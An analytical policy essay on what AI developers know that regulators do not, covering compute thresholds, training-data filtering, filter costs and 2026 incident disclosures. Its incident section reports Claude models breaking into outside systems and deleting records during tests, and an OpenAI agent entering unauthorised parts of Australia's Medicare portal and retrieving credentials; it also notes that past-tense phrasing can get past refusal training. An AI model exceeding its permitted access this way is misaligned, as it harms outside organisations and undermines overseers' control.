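The knowledge needed to keep a training run going is mostly about the run itself. Someone who could have fixed Marin's loss spikes in an afternoon would not know from that skill how many harmless requests a filter should be allowed to block, whether the plasmid question was coursework, or what a company would do to stay just under a threshold. These are matters of biology, the public's tolerance for inconvenience and how companies behave under rules, and officials and outside specialists have their own experience of them.

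The skills overlap in elicitation and in judging test results, where an official who had never worked closely with a large model could easily accept a weak argument. To predict and diagnose training runs, she can mostly rely on reading what others have done. Eric Schmidt's claim that no outsider can understand what is possible therefore applies much better to testing than to the rest of a developer's work.

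### How much of it is unwritten

High pay for researchers may reflect skill that can't be learned from a manual, but there are other possible explanations. Epoch AI's essay estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are about double even after adjusting for living costs. A company may also pay researchers for what they know of a rival's secrets, or to keep them from joining a rival. And since junior researchers have had little time to learn from frontier runs, their higher pay more likely reflects talent than accumulated know-how.

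Developers also say research judgement matters most. Microsoft AI's technical report on its own model, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), says progress comes from the ability to keep improving models rather than from any single model, and calls the process for doing this a "hill-climbing machine". Epoch AI's essay credits DeepSeek's researchers with "great research taste", a sense for which ideas are worth testing, because they devised two methods that save compute.

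I doubt that taste is most of what developers learn from large training runs. According to the same essay, AI labs use more compute for experiments than for anything else, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training runs. Staff who could sense what would work would run fewer experiments. Companies keep the results on file, including the failures, so a good part of what looks like judgement is probably withheld information about what the company has already tried.

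Some of what large training runs teach is now written down. Marin's logs and the Hugging Face playbook are public, and Nathan Lambert announced in his newsletter Interconnects that he has finished a book that tries to set out post-training knowledge. Before 2025, a newcomer would have had to learn much of this from colleagues. However, the open projects train smaller models than the frontier developers do, and even a complete book can leave a reader unable to do the work well.

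Amodei's best-known remark on the subject is more about withheld information than skill. At the same event in March 2025, he asked the US government to help protect AI companies from Chinese industrial espionage, and said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, and he was arguing for protection. Still, such a secret is only worth stealing if it works without its inventor. Finding those lines may have taken years of skilled work and many failed experiments, but a competent engineer can probably use them once they are written down. Hardly any safety rule would depend on them, however.

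### Why a four-month lag doesn't settle it

If training skill were deeply tacit, companies other than the few leaders should be far behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. The gap on its index of ability is 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

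Four months is a short lag. A new training run takes perhaps three, according to Epoch AI's essay, so a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would be nearly that far behind even if it had equal skill. Quick copying has precedents. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months.

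A short lag is hard to interpret because at least three things could produce it. Researchers change jobs and gossip, so the followers may have acquired tacit know-how by hiring the people who have it. Companies and academics also publish methods, and knowledge that spreads this way was never tacit or has stopped being so. Or the followers may train on a leading model's answers, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with its own model, Claude. Epoch AI's essay estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, when about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A company can copy abilities this way without its engineers learning how the original developer produced them.

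Some of the lag may also come from differences in compute rather than knowledge, since Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The LessWrong post's finding that public tests overstate the abilities of open models suggests the true gap could be wider. Measuring the lag between releases can also understate the lead, because a developer may have used a model internally for months before releasing it.

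The lag is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that only a handful of companies could ever know how to train such models. It reveals almost nothing about elicitation or safeguards, because a follower can match a leader's scores without testing its own model carefully.

### What xAI says left with an employee

Trade secret suits give a rare view of what companies think they lose when people leave. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) claims trade secret protection for nearly everything the company has developed, including "model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts, know-how, and more". Li had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July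 2025, deleted logs and renamed files to hide it, and resigned three days later with an offer from OpenAI. xAI had arranged the purchase of about $7 million of his shares, partly to keep him.

xAI says that Li admitted the copying in writing, while Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he has denied wrongdoing. OpenAI says that he never worked there.

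The complaint also claims that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and "years of engineering effort". A plaintiff has an incentive to put the value high, but if the claim is even roughly true, most of what xAI had learned was on a laptop in a form that outsiders could use.

In September 2025, xAI filed a separate suit accusing OpenAI of hiring away staff who knew xAI's source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers" (The Star, 2025, *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced the theft, or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

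xAI tried again with a narrower story about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted secrets because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good, holding that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had appealed.

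The copied files in the first suit would be withheld information. The second suit depended partly on what an engineer might explain to another company in an interview, which is close to the general skill that trade secret law lets workers take to a new job. An engineer's tacit skill would hardly appear in these cases, however valuable it was, because companies can only sue over what they can describe. Few suits will show how much stolen files help a rival, because it is hard to prove that a company used a secret inside a model, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses.

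### When AI agents do the engineering

An engineer who fixes a run by instinct may leave no record of how, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, works in text that a computer can store. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise that work and the company used its own models to rate it. If agents do more of the engineering, I expect more of a developer's know-how to end up in records that a law could require it to share. I infer this from how agents work, and nobody has measured it.

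*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that language models can learn from experts' decisions, put into words the tacit knowledge behind them, and so help novices learn it. If so, a developer could apply the same method to its own staff and records.

The inference could fail for several reasons. A log of commands shows what the agent did, but the reasons the agent gives for its choices may not be the real ones. Any judgement it has is stored in its weights, which nobody can read like a manual. The people who supervise agents still decide which questions to pursue, and may still not record their reasons. The developers would also own the logs, and an official might be unable to find the ten pages that matter among millions without a capable model of her own to search them.

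In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI to speed up AI research were noticeable but not yet "game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, and suggested that companies with more computing power could then pull further ahead. Outsiders might then know less about frontier training than they do now, even though more of what they don't know would be written down in files.

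## Undisclosed compute and training data

Training a model requires a dataset and time on chips, so every developer has some record of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists what developers know and others don't: which data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. The report calls these differences information asymmetries. They would remain even if researchers closed every scientific gap.

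The same authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk writing bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Companies already have much of the evidence on compute and data, and waiting won't make them disclose it. Outsiders can't afford to reconstruct it by repeating the work, because the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

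### What developers used to publish

Developers were once fairly open about compute and training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its training compute (about 3×10²³ FLOP) and the share of training drawn from each of five data sources. The paper described two of the five only as collections of books from the internet. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM reported what share of the chips' top speed the training run used. In March 2023 OpenAI left the size, hardware, compute and dataset of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

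Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

The most complete measure of what companies now publish is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025, and the average was 41 points. The table gives the share of available points that some of these companies earned in four subjects.

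| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 33% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| Size, make-up and accessibility of the data | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 26% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Google and xAI each earned their single compute point by disclosing that they own the machines they use. Only IBM named the sources it licenses data from, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other developers. Companies disclose much more about the rules their users must follow, which are easy to publish and which regulators expect to see.

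The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates how much less companies disclose, partly because Wan and colleagues made the test harder. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

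Some companies did withdraw information, however. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its model's compute (6×10²³ FLOP) and energy use in 2024, but neither in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, gave OpenAI 14% and Meta 57% for compute, and the 2025 edition gave them zero and 22%. The average for compute rose from 17% to 26% between the two editions, but only because the 2025 edition includes IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Both scored 100%, and the other 11 companies averaged 12%.

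IBM's perfect marks on data and compute prove that a company can compile this information, but not that a frontier developer would lose little by publishing it. IBM estimates that its model cost $10 million in total, and Writer puts its own at $7 million to $8 million. Both sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask what went into a model they'll be answerable for. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models probably took the most compute were the least open.

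### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can estimate compute better than anything else on the list, because training uses large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Even so, Epoch AI's table of models, which runs to May 2026, has no training compute figure for most of the newest closed models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, and labels both "Speculative". The table also lacks a figure for the open-weight model GLM-5, so a missing figure doesn't always mean that the company is hiding something. But most of the open-weight models from late 2025 have a figure, usually with a label that indicates more confidence.

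These gaps affect any count of the models a law would cover. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its count can include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so an official who relied on it would miss some of the models that developers disclose least about.

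Estimates of a company's total computing power are better, though still rough. In a May newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI called its figures for frontier developers more tentative than its usual data. By September it had published ranges for five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 was 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. It is wide because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them in other products, and outsiders can't see how it divides them.

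The lowest estimate for the smallest of the five was about 550,000 chips, so any of them could have set aside 100,000 for a single training run. The total doesn't show whether any of them did, or for how long.

### How one missing number decides whether a law applies

California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. To work out whether a model is above that line, one multiplies four quantities:

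compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is a chip's average speed as a share of its top speed. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and runs stop for repairs.

Suppose an official learns that a developer used 100,000 chips for 30 days and that each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about right for an H100. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. At full speed the chips would have done 2.59×10²⁶ operations, so the answer depends on utilization:

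- at 35%, the run took 9.1×10²⁵ FLOP and the law doesn't apply;
- at 40%, it took 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP and the law does.

The two sides meet at 38.6% utilization, and an outsider has no good way to tell 35% from 40%. Google's PaLM paper reported 46% utilization for PaLM and about 21% for GPT-3, so the plausible range is far wider than the gap that matters. The official might have found the number of chips from power contracts and the run time from a remark by staff, but the utilization figure comes from the developer's own monitoring software. It is withheld information because the company has it on file and any competent engineer could use it.

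A company that knows its own utilization can also plan a training run to stay below the threshold. At 40% utilization, a run stopped after 28 days would finish at 9.7×10²⁵ operations. The regulator can't find this out if it has to show that the law covers the company before it can demand the records.

### What counts as training

Even if a developer hands over its logs, the official still has to decide which computation to count. Many developers now use synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated for training. Generating it takes compute, sometimes a lot, and the data can make the next model more capable. But the only compute it adds to the final training run is what's needed to process it.

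For a model near the 10²⁶ threshold, the choice of what to count as training compute could determine whether it crosses. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, counting synthetic data that took about half as much compute as the final run would put the total above the threshold. A broader definition would have an even larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI uses "training compute" for the final run alone, and by that measure GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall.

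The compute used in a single training run can be counted in two ways. Google reported two utilization figures for PaLM, 46%, which excludes calculations the chips repeated to save memory, and 58%, which includes them. An official who used the higher figure would calculate a total a quarter larger for the same run.

Lawmakers have to choose whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and developers' information can't settle that choice by itself. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, while SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and doesn't mention synthetic data. A sensible choice does depend on some things that developers know. How much compute they use to generate synthetic data is withheld information. How much this adds to a model's ability, compared with using the same compute for training, is partly withheld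 too, because the companies have run the experiments. Whether those results will hold for the next generation of models is an open scientific question. When one batch of synthetic text is used to train five models, somebody also has to divide the compute among them, but accountants settle questions like that by writing down a convention, and none of these questions requires the feel for a training run that engineers acquire on the job.

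### What the developer left out of the data

The most important training-data information for a safety regulator may be what the developer removed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. To filter the data, a developer runs software that flags documents on, say, how to make a pathogen more infectious, and removes them before training.

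As with compute, one unpublished figure about training data can change a regulator's assessment of a model. If a raw collection contains a million documents that would help someone build a biological weapon, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 50,000 for the model to learn from, while one that catches 99.5% leaves 5,000. The developer can estimate the rate by having specialists read a sample of what the filter let through. If it has, the estimate is withheld information, as are the filter's instructions and the number of documents removed. If it hasn't, a regulator would want to know that too.

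Deciding which documents are dangerous takes a biologist's judgement, some of which may be tacit, but the biologist need not work for an AI company. Scientists don't yet know how many such documents are enough to teach a model a dangerous skill, so an official could learn that 5,000 got into the training data and still not know whether that was too many.

Knowing whether a developer filtered its training data could help a regulator interpret the developer's test results. Suppose a developer reports that its model did badly on a test of dangerous biology. If the training data didn't include the relevant material, the score is probably a fair measure of what the model can do. If the developer filtered nothing and only trained the model to refuse, the model may still have the knowledge, and a tester might get it out by phrasing the request differently. Bengio and colleagues note that putting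 a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past such training.

The difference matters even more for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away. In research, models trained on filtered data have resisted this tampering better. But filters make mistakes, developers have trouble applying them to very large datasets, and a model that can search the web may look up what the filter removed.

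The official would also want to know whether the training data included the test questions, because that would inflate the score. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this.

### Reasons for withholding, in public and in confidence

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to disclose little about their data, including intellectual property, competition and the security of their models. They add that secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed work. Some of the legitimate reasons are much weaker when a developer reports to an authority that must keep the information confidential.

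Competition is the most obvious reason for withholding these details. If developers spend most of their money finding out what works, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests, a rival who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A detailed data mix could reveal much of what works, far more than a single total for compute. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and one developer has challenged that law in court. A confidential filing avoids most of the competitive harm, though an official might leak it or later take a job with another developer.

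Security is a good reason not to publish some details in either case. A list of every document that a filter removed as dangerous would help anyone planning an attack find useful material, and thieves can steal it from a government computer as well as from a company's. An authority could reduce that risk by asking for counts and error rates, or by reading the list on the developer's premises. An attacker would probably gain little from the compute total. Companies can also say more about security than they sometimes claim. Anthropic and Google both cite it as a reason not to disclose other items, yet both were among the eight companies that explained, to Wan and colleagues' satisfaction, how they protect their models from theft.

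Privacy is a strong reason not to publish training data, which may include users' conversations and personal details from the web. It is a weaker reason not to give an authority a full copy, which would expose the same people to a smaller audience. It is hardly a reason to withhold a list of sources, a filter's error rate or a compute figure, because none of these need contain anything about a particular person.

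Confidential filing does less to address the fear of copyright suits than developers' other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by authors, and Wan and colleagues think such litigation discourages developers from describing their data. A company may believe its training was lawful and still not want to give its opponents a list of sources. A court might order the company or the authority to produce a confidential filing, so the company has nearly as much reason to be vague in private as in public. Lawmakers could bar the use of these filings as evidence in copyright suits, and authors could still ask a court for the company's own records, as they do now.

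## Undisclosed incidents and safeguard costs

To decide whether an AI law is worth having, officials need to know what has gone wrong so far and what it would cost to prevent similar problems. Developers hold most of the records on both, and several breaches in 2026 showed how long such records can go undisclosed.

### Breaches in 2026 and when people learned of them

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old test records for similar cases, and both found some. Anthropic gave the dates of its incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Most of the dates for OpenAI's incidents come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which the Australian technology news site Information Age compiled from government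 emails and text messages.

| What happened | When | Developer knew | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | Date not published | 9 September |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic couldn't reach | 30 July |
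| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI models collected data from three other Australian public bodies | June | Mid-August | September | 24 September |

The Medicare portal gives researchers statistics from the national health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products to research government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and entered parts of the portal it had no permission to enter. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

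Anthropic's breaches all happened in exercises that test hacking ability. Its staff told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises.

The table is far from complete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini also broke into several systems, but gives no dates.

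### What a regulator could not have known

Anthropic didn't know about any of its own breaches until late July, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. By Anthropic's dates, Claude models broke into outside systems in January and April. If a regulator had asked the company in June for a list of such incidents, it could honestly have reported none. Dario Amodei published his essay asking for mandatory third-party testing that same month. Similarly, OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare breach from June until August.

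All that time, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked for it. Strictly speaking, the companies weren't withholding anything yet, and an official with a copy of the files might not have found the evidence either. OpenAI is using about 7,000 graphics chips to review some 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

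Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January breach, which staff found only after they started gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. A developer's report of three incidents, or none, means little unless it also gives the size of the search.

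Before July, a regulator could still have asked whether anyone had checked that the test machines were offline, and how closely staff read the transcripts. Anthropic has since acknowledged that checking the machines and transcripts more carefully might have prevented the breaches or exposed the problem sooner.

Once a developer knows about a breach, its undisclosed record of that breach is withheld information in the ordinary sense. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach within three days and the public within six. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 29 days later. In those weeks Australian officials couldn't have known that a government website had a weakness others might also find, or that a company abroad was giving a model with reduced safeguards access to the live internet.

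The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI knew, and the agency was responsible for only the last five of those days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

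Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a fair reason to delay a public announcement, especially since describing an unrepaired weakness can help attackers, but not to withhold a private message from the portal's owner, who can't repair a weakness without knowing about it. Kwon conceded this, telling the inquiry that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

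The government had the information from 10 September, but the public did not. OpenAI had written to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have understood the incident best, heard about it only on 19 September. Until Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and other outlets reported the prime minister's announcement on 24 September, people running similar websites elsewhere had no reason to check them.

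### First accounts and later corrections

OpenAI's notice was inaccurate despite the extra weeks of checking. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI's public statement ten days later, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

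On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' dealings with the other Australian sites appeared normal and limited to public information. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its model had also received configuration details and operational logs from a system at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Services Australia was checking its own logs against the company's account, but ministers still had to rely heavily on what OpenAI told them.

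Anthropic moved faster but had to correct more. In July it reported three incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said that in the worst one, a model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. By September Anthropic had found the fourth incident and disclosed that the model in that worst case had also deleted records. It withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. After re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with the evidence altered, its staff had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on.

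The cause of the breaches affects which rule would help. If a badly configured network caused them, lawmakers could require test machines to be offline, and any competent network engineer could inspect them. If the models themselves tend to keep going regardless, that rule would remove only one opportunity, and people would still connect the same models to the internet every day. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and points to the extra safeguards on its released products. However, when it simulated the situation of the worst-behaved model, Claude Mythos 5, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

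Anthropic could disclose the dates and the damage in an afternoon. Explaining the models' behaviour required access to the models and considerable practised judgement, and Anthropic still found no single root cause. Why the models behaved as they did is at least partly an open scientific question.

### What a filter adds to the bill

A filter is often a second AI model that checks what passes between the user and the main model, which takes compute and makes every answer a little more expensive to produce. Customers whose harmless requests keep getting refused may also switch to a competitor.

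Anthropic has published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), even though Anthropic had built it from a smaller Claude model to reduce the added compute. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, though another sample could easily have given 15 or 24.

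A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage design in which a very light check looks at all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full filter that uses more compute. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where a filter makes decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, a figure that includes justified refusals. Among the systems compared, the one that used the least compute was also the hardest to get past.

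The newer filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous filter, a figure easily mistaken for a share of the main model's compute. If the previous filter used 23.7% of inference compute, the newer one uses 0.83%, which rounds to 1%. Anthropic may have measured the 3.5% against another version of the filter, which would change the result.

### The same rule on a $1 billion budget

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on inference and earns $1.2 billion from it, and a proposed rule would require a filter like Anthropic's.

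| Assumed cost of the filter | Extra spending per year | What remains of the $200 million margin |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7%, the 2025 figure | $237 million | A loss of $37 million |
| 3.5%, the 2026 figure misread as a share of inference spending | $35 million | $165 million |
| 1%, the 2026 figure converted and rounded up | $10 million | $190 million |

With the 2025 filter, the developer could truthfully tell a legislature that the rule would eliminate its profit, but with the newer filter the same rule would take a twentieth of it. Someone who has never trained a model can follow this arithmetic, but she needs the overhead figure, which the developer measures. She should also ask what the overhead is a percentage of and when the company measured it, because a figure that was accurate in January 2025 was badly out of date a year later.

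A smaller developer could fairly object that Anthropic's figures don't apply to it. The 2025 paper's subtitle refers to thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to get past a filter, and the 23.7% covers only running the filter. A small company would have to spread the expense of red teaming over less revenue, and it may have no small model of its own to build a filter from. Filters for other dangers may also refuse more harmless requests. A filter that blocks help with hacking, for instance, will probably inconvenience many security staff who ask the same questions for good reasons.

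Developers publish much less about what other safeguards cost. OpenAI's figure for its log review is detailed enough for a rough check, since $500,000 a day for 7,000 chips comes to about $3 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price. Kwon was vaguer about safety research, telling the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment (getting models to act as people intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That could mean 11% or 14%, a difference that would be $150 million on a compute budget of $5 billion.

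### Evidence that nobody produces

A duty to disclose works only if there is something to disclose. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) describes four ways a company can keep others from learning about a risk. It can influence what research is done and how (information generation), control who sees the results inside and outside the firm (information visibility), shape how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), or avoid recognising the risk at all (acknowledgment). These categories come from the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, so they suggest what might go wrong in AI companies but do not prove that it has.

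Mandatory disclosure mostly gives regulators access to what companies already know, since a company cannot disclose the results of a study it never ran. Before its models' breaches, Anthropic had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. Its pre-release checks therefore gave no warning, and a regulator with access to all of the company's files would have had none either.

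Anthropic seems not to have thought of that test, and has since added one like it. But a company can also benefit from not knowing. A developer that never searches its old transcripts has no incidents to report and will look safer than OpenAI and Anthropic, which did search. A developer that has never built a filter has no overhead figure and can keep predicting that the overhead would be ruinous.

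Some of Ezell and Bucknall's seven policy options, such as ordering companies to run experiments or moving risk assessment outside the firm, could help produce the missing evidence. They also propose changes to liability rules and legal privileges. Companies may avoid investigating because plaintiffs can use a frank internal study in court, and these changes could make them less afraid to do so. All these options are hard to design. An official who wants to order a useful experiment has to know which one to ask for, so her lack of practical skill matters much more than it does when she asks for a list of incidents. She can partly make up for it by copying existing tests. For example, Anthropic has described its new tests, and a regulator could ask other developers to run them.

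Employees are another source of existing evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how serious the risks were. They argued that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns outside. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal.

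They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. Unsurprisingly for people bound by confidentiality, they gave no example of a hidden risk in the letter, so readers had to take its central claim on trust. The Medicare breach is a small example of what they described. An OpenAI employee with a safe channel to the Australian authorities could have told them about the breach between 12 August and 10 September, but not in June or July, when nobody at the company knew about it.

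## What developers' objections to particular rules rest on

A company that opposes a particular bill usually has to say why, in a letter to a legislator or a complaint to a court. Those reasons are easier to test than a general claim that outsiders don't understand AI.

Some objections rest on unwritten skill, withheld information or an open scientific question. A company may also object to a rule because of its cost, its conflict with another law or the competitive disadvantage it would bring.

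### The letters on SB 1047

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most powerful models. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, companies would have had to be able to shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" that their models didn't cause a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have required outside audits from 2028 and, from 2027, let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, change the definition of a covered model.

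OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter of 21 August, though it said it supported federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. OpenAI also expected the bill to slow innovation and drive talent out of California. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* lists national security among the company's concerns. Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". If he was right, OpenAI's objections did not depend on officials knowing too little, and a reader could accept them all and still think California was able to write a good rule.

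In July, Anthropic sent a letter headed "Support If Amended". It asked the legislature to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", which penalises a company for poor precautions before anything has gone wrong, to deterrence. It also asked for the removal of requirements that it considered potentially burdensome and counterproductive. Its main reason, quoted in the forum post *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, was that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and the field was "still iterating to determine best practices", so the bill should concentrate on companies that caused actual catastrophes.

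That objection rests on an open scientific question. Anthropic claimed that nobody had settled the best practices yet, not that it knew them and doubted officials could learn them.

Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill would give companies real incentives to think about foreseeable risks, because courts would consider their safety plans when assessing liability. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains that Anthropic had found the Frontier Model Division's guidance too inflexible for such an early stage of AI. The amendments abolished the division but gave some of its powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors, and Anthropic still had concerns about auditing.

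Relying on deterrence still requires expertise in government, but it must come from the investigators and courts that later decide whether a company took reasonable care, rather than from the officials who write the rules. That expertise helps only after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe.

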